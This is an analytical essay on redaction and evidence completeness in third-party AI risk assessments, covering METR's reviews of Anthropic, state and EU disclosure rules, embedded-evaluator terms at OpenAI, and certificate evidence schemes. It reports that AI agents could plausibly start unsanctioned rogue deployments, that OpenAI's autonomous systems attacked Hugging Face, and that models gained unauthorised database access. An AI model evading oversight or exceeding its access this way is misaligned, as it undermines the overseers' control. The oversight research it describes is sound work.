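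A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this distinction. In the invented case, a reviewer might test Model X separately and become confident in it, but find the firm's 500 conversations too easy to prove anything. The hospital could reasonably find that opinion reassuring, but shouldn't treat it as support for the certificate.

Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in this report. But a report can withhold important evidence without blacking out any passages, and this one's argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey responses that the public couldn't see. Again, METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left them out.

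### One statement about four companies

Later in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which its staff wrote their own analysis of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of reviewing a company's argument. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI.

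METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says the broader analysis and deeper access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

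In a redaction summary statement at the top, METR writes that, except where it notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". It would have "qualified" this statement, much as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion, if it had considered other redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR calls this a subjective judgement.

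Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR neither qualified the statement nor mentioned those removals individually. An unqualified statement therefore means that METR thinks the missing material wouldn't have changed its conclusions, though readers might still have found that material interesting.

The companies could also leave without a public announcement at any point before they approved the release of their private information. METR prepared a private report for each company before that approval, so a company could read its results before deciding whether to stay. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If the companies with the worst results tend to leave, the remaining ones will make the industry look safer than it is, just as publishing only the best of 20 test campaigns lowers the reported failure rate.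 METR could reduce this problem by publishing the number of companies that start, even without naming them.

METR says openly that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the terms it accepted, the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the unannounced exit partly for that reason, and set "a relatively high bar" for resisting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

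The people who vouched for the redactions had also decided which ones were worth disputing, and they had reason to avoid disputes. None of this shows that METR's conclusions are wrong, and METR stands by them. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, but they had no right to approve the final report.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR next studied a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews, compared with one for the pilot review, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

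Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", so that outsiders could understand its systems almost as well as the company does. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

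The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was very different from the one in May. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

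METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the assessment's conclusions rest largely on hidden evidence, and roughly what kinds, which is more useful than a general assurance that nothing important is missing.

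Readers still can't repeat the reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. A second honest reviewer might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same files, so readers are relying on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. The result also depends on which models are included. METR's estimate from Anthropic's version of a common capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

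The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference that nobody could have noticed from the public version alone. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

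METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold.

METR's reviewers don't always get this level of access. Sixteen days earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had assessed another part of the same August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, under older terms that let the company veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. They describe their work as relatively lightweight.

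### Trusting the reviewer instead of the developer

If one outside reviewer sees all the evidence, readers no longer have to take the developer's word for what a redaction contains. They have to trust the reviewer instead, and the reviewer needs the developer's permission to see the evidence.

Access is a bigger part of this problem than money because it is harder to replace. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. METR's list of updates records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, but METR can't examine private files that Anthropic refuses to share. Anthropic can also turn to other evaluators, and already works with SecureBio and Accenture.

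The published reviews show that METR has criticised Anthropic despite depending on it. METR prompted the correction about the chain of thought, exposed the miscounted survey response and disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. These are good reasons to prefer a reviewed report to an unreviewed one. But the reviews can't show how often METR dropped a smaller point, which it says it sometimes did.

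A reviewer can rely less on the developer's documents by testing the developer's systems directly. The developer still has to grant access, but it doesn't write the results. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

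A second reviewer would also help, especially with ambiguous evidence, but each reviewer who holds secrets gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. To limit the exposure, the second reviewer could read only a random sample of the redacted passages, as the auditor did with the invented firm's transcripts.

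Many commercial secrets lose their value within a few years. Anthropic could publish a commitment to each redacted passage now and open it once the secret is no longer valuable. Readers could then check whether METR had judged the redactions fairly. This wouldn't work for information that stays dangerous.

METR has given several reasons for accepting the present arrangement. In 2025 it considered Anthropic's review of METR's draft reasonable because the material was sensitive, and understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions. It regards the four-company pilot as a step towards assessments that others can repeat, and thinks future ones need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

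According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its 2026 work goes much deeper than its early evaluations, but METR still says the four-company pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A regulator that accepted such a review in place of a formal audit would be giving it more weight than METR does.

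## Who decides what is withheld, and what must be said about it?

Anthropic chose what to redact from the reports that METR reviewed. Laws in California and New York, along with a voluntary EU code, set some rules for the risk documents that developers publish. Elsewhere, the terms depend on what an evaluator can negotiate.

### The reasons to withhold, and the replies

Privacy is usually the easiest reason to accept for withholding evidence, since the hospital loses nothing when the customer's name is removed from transcript 137. More is lost when an evaluator grades real conversations. Someone who mentions an illness, a job and a small town is identifiable without a name, and the illness may be the detail that made the model's answer wrong. An evaluator can change such details, but then readers are grading a conversation that never happened. It is better to ask people for consent, or to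 let an auditor read the originals.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for withholding transcripts, but withholding them for this reason also hinders verification more, because the dangerous transcripts are disproportionately failures. The risk justifies hiding only the dangerous details. The invented firm could still publish its rubric, the number of failures among the 40 withheld transcripts and the type of harm in each. A specialist with the right clearance could read the rest. How long the danger lasts also matters. A trick for defeating Model X's safeguards is dangerous until the developer blocks it, whereas instructions for making a toxic gas stay dangerous.

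Keeping test items secret protects future tests, but it prevents the hospital from judging whether the items resemble its patients' questions. The firm could publish 50 of its 500 items, chosen at random, and write 50 new ones for the next test. A sample of that size would probably expose a widespread fault, as with spot checks for missing transcripts. The firm also has no reason to hide harmless items it no longer uses.

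Security is a good reason to delay publication. A report that a company's monitoring misses a certain attack is useful to attackers until the company fixes the gap. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors therefore include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay needs a fixed end, or a company could prevent publication by never fixing the problem. Researchers who find software flaws commonly allow 90 days.

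Trade secrets are the hardest case. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the labs' past dealings who said that crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, METR needed to know how scale and training changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which a competitor would also want to know.

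Commercial pressure makes such redactions harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI may both soon sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, according to Reuters. This gives them more reason to protect valuable secrets and to withhold bad news, and an outsider can't tell which motive prompted a redaction.

### Can standards develop while the evidence stays private?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra works at METR but published the essay in a personal capacity in September. It concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies' statements about this are too vague to prove or disprove.

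Cotra thinks the industry will eventually need shared technical standards. To discuss them, people first have to know how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. So outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult questions.

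Cotra gives three arguments for publishing:

- AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. The documents they publish now rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain less than employees from faster development, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
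- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated properly, and a company could get away with choosing a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that investigators have limited time and must negotiate redactions. METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models, explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as its writers can. Readers of METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research, published about six weeks after Cotra's essay, were much less able to do this.

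Cotra's first argument conflicts with trade secrecy because it depends on competitors learning how a company works. Giving up secrecy about monitoring methods, test designs and incidents seems a small sacrifice. But details about training methods and computing power could help a rival build a stronger model sooner. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development should take it seriously. Cotra's case is therefore much stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about training.

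Some certificates also make claims precise enough to check, such as "12 failures in 500 conversations", so the complaint about vagueness doesn't apply to them. It does apply to claims like "the risk is very low", which are hard to verify.

### California's rule on redactions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has the clearest rule on what a developer must tell readers about a redaction. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

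A developer may redact these documents where necessary for any of five purposes:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law

The published version must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, whereas the EU requires documents about high-risk AI systems to be kept for ten.

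If the developer of Model X removed a passage about its monitoring, a useful note would be "two paragraphs on how we detect stolen passwords, removed for cybersecurity". The law's qualification could also permit just "removed for cybersecurity" if the developer believed the longer note would help attackers.

Under the redaction rule, nobody has to approve the developer's reasons, and the unredacted text doesn't automatically go to anyone. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and METR had to read one passage to tell that Anthropic had wrongly labelled it as intellectual property.

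The rule also covers only text that a developer removes from a document it has to publish. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, not transcripts or test items, so a developer can leave out the transcripts and items without marking a redaction. The rule does not apply to a certificate from an independent testing firm either, so the hypothetical firm could withhold its 40 transcripts without telling the hospital why.

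California's government receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California exempts these reports from its public-records law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that the public currently hears about safety incidents at AI labs only when the labs choose to disclose them.

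*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, looks at the year since SB 53 passed. It describes the law as a way to get evidence, in which California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. In that year, some hypothetical risks became documented incidents, including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

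Much about the law is still unsettled. According to the Carnegie report, California has yet to work out how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports it receives. The report also urges the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. So it is too early to say whether the redaction rule works. (Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which it discloses.)

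### New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Under the legislature's original version, from June 2025, the public would get a redacted safety protocol, while the attorney general and the state's homeland-security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

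The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar distinction. Developers who sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The report must be unredacted unless national-security law requires redactions. Developers also give the office the unredacted framework that describes how they manage the most serious risks.

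The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is needed to assess or reduce those risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The EU arrangement is better for checking whether a redaction was justified, because an official can compare the public summary with the full report. But the office has to keep business secrets confidential, so a hospital may never learn the result. In California, the hospital at least gets a note at each redaction.

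### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have promised to use outside auditors as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic summarises this as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

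A pledge to hire an auditor doesn't settle what evidence the auditor sees or what it may publish. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presents its November agreements with outside assessors as part of fulfilling the accord. OpenAI and each assessor negotiated the restrictions on evidence and publication in those agreements.

### Bargaining over what evaluators may publish

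In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies planned to use embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. That month a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such placements, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports.

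Two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to competitors. The ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and banning evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two people. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

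Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't fit all of its work. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

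These replies confirm part of the story. A right to approve reports is editorial control, even if it is temporary, and a new firm is least able to refuse it. OpenAI's position is easier to reconcile with its promise if "editorial independence" covers an evaluator's conclusions but not all the evidence for them. Amodei's statement was also about key findings. Neither promise meant that evaluators could publish all their evidence.

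Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators would work at the company and could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. These terms improved on those of some of METR's earlier reviews, which Anthropic could have vetoed, but Anthropic could still redact the evidence.

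### OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three study whether models behave as their developers intend and whether safeguards work. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine some of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can also use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

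Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The restriction on internal models may matter more than the redactions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. If the internal model behaved worse than the released ones, Transluce couldn't publish that result, so its public report could be more favorable than its full findings.

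The agreement partly makes up for this. The safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction or a refusal of access, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

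Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and their ability to assess those conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it lets the company keep an awkward fact out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

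OpenAI even restricts Apollo's conversations with its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and also said that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

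Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and many critics judge the programme by that promise. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much Apollo could see. Apollo had planned to send six people for four months and to publish two reports. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo would assess four claims:

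1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests don't provoke them into doing so.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

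Chen's word "initial" leaves open the possibility that Apollo would get more access later. But OpenAI had already said the first stage would include selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, records of suspicious behaviour and researchers to explain them. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI offered less than that in the talks. Outsiders can't check this because they haven't seen the offer.

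Records from one part of one model's training might support the first claim Apollo set out to assess, but only for that part of the training. They would not show what models had done during internal use, and Zhao and colleagues' proof implies that any claim about that use would remain inconclusive. Nightingale reached the same view in a memo, describing the access as "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Nightingale's concern that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

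A narrow scope can be acceptable if the claims are equally narrow. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest of its type, and METR is looking for misbehaviour only in that run. Apollo could also narrow its claims to match its access. Readers would then learn less about OpenAI's models, but they wouldn't mistake a study of one part of training for a judgement on all four claims.

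Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Without that right, an evaluator might have had to choose between leaving quietly and publishing a report whose weakness it couldn't explain.

### Who proposes a redaction, who can contest it and who sees the original

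These arrangements divide the decisions differently:

| Arrangement | Who chooses or requests redactions | Who can contest them | Who sees the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general, by going to court | The developer keeps it for five years |
| EU code of practice | The developer, for the public summary | The AI Office can compare the two versions | The AI Office |
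| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | METR, which can also say whether its findings depend on hidden evidence | METR and Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, through OpenAI's executives and then a board committee | Transluce, OpenAI and the committee |

It makes sense for the developer to propose redactions, since it knows best which details are secret, but it should do so after the evaluator has written a full draft. The developer then has to point to particular passages and give a reason for each, which leaves a record of what it removed. If the developer instead limits what the evaluator can see, the evidence never gets into a draft, so readers won't see a redaction mark in the report. Transluce plans to publish the requests that developers refuse, which is a good way to expose these limits.

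The person who settles a disagreement should not work for either side. The committee that hears Transluce's appeals is independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. A regulator or an agreed arbitrator could read a disputed passage and decide whether the stated reason for withholding it applies. This needn't be slow or expensive, since METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report involved only five redacted passages.

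Someone outside the company should also hold the original, or at least be able to check that a document is the original. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information, but an attorney general who asks for it four years later would have to trust the developer that nobody had edited it. A developer could make this checkable by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted document when it releases the redacted one.

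For the invented certificate, suppose the developer of Model X asks the firm to withhold the 40 transcripts on the grounds that they are dangerous. The firm could agree, give all 40 to a regulator, and tell the hospital that the developer asked for this and why. If the regulator found that ten of them were embarrassing but not dangerous, it could order the firm to release those ten. The hospital's worst-case range would then shrink from 8 percentage points to 6.

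## How should a certificate record the completeness of its evidence?

The simplest approach would be to print "partial evidence" on any certificate with a gap. But gaps differ greatly in their consequences, as the invented certificate shows:

| What is missing | What it means for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Customers' names in the transcripts | Nothing, because no verdict depends on a name |
| 40 dangerous transcripts that a regulator holds | The failure rate is between 1.8% and 9.8%, and the regulator could settle it |
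| The judge model's rubric | Nobody can regrade any of the 500 conversations |
| The log of the firm's other runs | Nobody can tell whether the firm published its best campaign |

A hospital that reads only "partial evidence" on a certificate can't tell which of these gaps exists, why it exists, whether anyone independent has seen the missing material, or which of the certificate's claims to doubt.

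A single label can also lead readers to blame the wrong party. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well developers have engineered an AI agent, on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes. In a trial on 30 public code repositories, with language models as judges, 12 repositories had no settled level, and nine of those had a range of zero to one stripe. Someone who saw only the zero would think the developers had failed the basic requirements, but no repository had received a failing rating on any of them. The judges had left some key requirements unrated, and in every such case the material they needed was in the repository but hadn't been shown to them. The next version of the method will record whether material was "not shown" to the judges or "not found" in the software.

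A software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program, can also be incomplete. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from 13 other countries ask whoever writes the list to state, for each missing entry, whether the information is unknown or withheld. The author should also give recipients a way to ask about redacted security information. Recipients may treat the list as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

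### What existing schemes record

Several research proposals from 2026 replace the single label with separate results. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, gives two verdicts on each action that an AI agent takes. One concerns permission, and is "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate". The other concerns the computer:

- "Attested" means that a signed hardware report matches the approved set-up.
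- "Contested" means that the report is genuine but doesn't match.
- "Expired" means that the report, or something needed to check it, is out of date.

Sokolov always reports the two verdicts as a pair. The most worrying pair is "authorised, contested", where the agent's own log looks fine but the computer was running something else. In a small trial on an emulated security chip, the checking software returned "contested" after Sokolov changed the recorded measurement of the model, and "expired" after Sokolov replayed an old report. None of the three hardware verdicts fits a test that produced no report.

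Naik and colleagues separate the quality of a safeguard from the strength of the evidence for it. They rate the safeguard from 0 to 3 and give the evidence one of seven levels, each with a credit that counts towards the final score:

| Evidence level | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None that the assessor could use | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or settings | 0.70 |
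| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | Tests that the assessor ran | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both assessor and developer | 1.00 |

(For a few requirements that no run could demonstrate, code earns 0.90.) The credits are the researchers' own judgement, and nobody has calibrated them.

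The main distinction in *EIO-Agents* is between evidence that can show what an agent did and evidence that can't. A message telling an agent to leak a password shows that somebody attempted an attack, but not that the agent obeyed. Of the specification's 110 combinations of evidence type and source, only 11 can show an agent's behaviour on their own, and three more can when the record also includes the agent's request to use a tool.

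An AI judge's opinion never counts as proof under these rules, however many judges agree. So all 12 failures in the invented certificate would be "unproven" until a person or an ordinary program confirmed them, even if every transcript were public. That seems too strict for a failure rate, which can still be useful with a few grading errors, but reasonable for a claim that Model X gave someone instructions for a weapon.

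The specification also defines seven states for a claim. A claim can pass, fail, not apply or remain unresolved. The other three states record faults in the evaluation itself: invalid evidence, incomplete evidence and evaluator error. An unknown result never counts as a pass.

A design from October 2026 applies the same thinking to the claims in an agent's answers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, link each claim to the passage that is supposed to support it and to the steps the agent took. They report four things separately:

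- integrity: whether the records are unchanged
- replay: whether someone can repeat the checks from the saved files, with a separate result for running the agent again
- meaning: whether the passage supports the claim
- access: which version of the source the agent saw, and whether it was allowed to read it

Their tests show why the third result needs its own check. The software rejected all 144 records in which they had altered a quotation, reordered the steps or made a similar change, but it accepted all 16 claims that they had worded to mislead. Its simple test of meaning checks only whether at least half of a claim's words appear in the passage, so "Model X gave no dangerous instructions" would pass if the passage read "Model X gave dangerous instructions". In a later test on 384 pairs of claims and passages, a stricter check reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted from 32% to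 7%. The design also works only if the software that records the run can be trusted.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format for evidence about individual decisions by AI systems. Each comparison between records has one of five results: "satisfied", "failure", "missing", "not evaluated" or "indeterminate". An experimental add-on handles evaluation results, and its rules prevent a test marked "not run" from becoming a pass.

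Joel Hillier, of the company Certisyn, independently wrote a program to check records in this format and ran it on 18 prepared cases. The program gave the expected answer in 17. In the remaining case, the expected result of the signature check was "pass", but the program returned "not evaluated". The signer's key had been revoked, so the program stopped before checking the signature. Abak attributes the mismatch to a mistake in the expected answer.

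The expected answers came with the cases, so the 17 matches are weaker evidence than a blind test would give. The mismatch is more informative because the program had never checked the signature, and readers would have taken a "pass" to mean that it was valid and a "fail" to mean that it was forged.

### Why the results have to stay separate

A score that combines a safeguard's rating with the strength of its evidence can rank a safeguard that the developer has only described above one that the assessor can see in the code. Naik and colleagues multiply the rating, as a fraction of 3, by the credit for the evidence. A strong safeguard that is only described earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate one that is visible in the code earns 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. For this reason, the researchers also publish the ratings and evidence levels separately.

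Averages can hide a complete failure. If Hu and colleagues had pooled their 144 altered records and 16 misleading claims, the software's success rate would have been 90%, even though it caught none of the misleading claims.

Each result also calls for a different response. If a file doesn't match its digest, the hospital should reject the file. If the file is missing, the hospital should ask for it. If a hardware report has expired, someone has to produce a new one. If the evidence is intact but doesn't support the claim, the issuer should withdraw the claim.

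A one-word summary is harmless if a fixed rule produces it and the separate results remain visible. In Abak's format, the summary is "failure" if any check failed, "incomplete" if none failed but at least one is unsettled, and "satisfied" otherwise.

The words also need definitions, because the schemes use some of them differently. In CISA's guidance, "withheld" means that the author is keeping information back. In Abak's format, it means that the person checking a record lacks something needed to reach a result, even if nobody chose to keep it back.

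### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors often have to report on accounts when some records are unavailable. The international standard for this is ISA 705. Under the Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), an auditor who can't get enough evidence considers whether undetected errors could be material and whether they could be pervasive. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to readers. It is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, could affect a substantial share of the accounts, or concerns information that readers need to understand them.

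| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

When evidence is missing, an auditor can give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the gap, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. For the invented certificate, withholding 40 of 500 transcripts would lead to a qualified opinion on a claim that the failure rate is below 5%, because the gap is limited but could change whether the claim holds. Losing the rubric would lead to a disclaimer, because the rubric affects every verdict.

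The standard also says the auditor must state why the evidence was unavailable, for example because a fire destroyed it or the managers refused to hand it over. If the managers refused, the auditor asks them to reconsider, then usually tells the people who oversee them and looks for another way to get the evidence. If another method works, there is no gap to report. If none does and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor should resign where possible, or else disclaim an opinion.

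The comparison fails when the auditor has seen evidence that the reader hasn't. A company's ledgers normally stay private after a clean audit, and auditors don't treat that privacy as a reason to qualify their opinion. ISA 705 deals only with evidence the auditor couldn't get, so it has no category for an auditor who has read all 40 dangerous transcripts on behalf of a hospital that may not read any. METR tried to address this situation with its redaction summary statement.

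A financial audit also gives all readers one opinion, whereas the 40 transcripts matter to a hospital with a 5% limit but not to one with a 10% limit. Under the Irish standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on a single item in the same report, at least under the same accounting rules. This would be a bad rule for AI certificates, because readers benefit from knowing which claims are sound, but its purpose is sensible. IAASA worries that discussing other matters beside a disclaimer could make the accounts seem more credible than they are. A certificate should therefore put its most important claim first, even if the verdict on it is "inconclusive".

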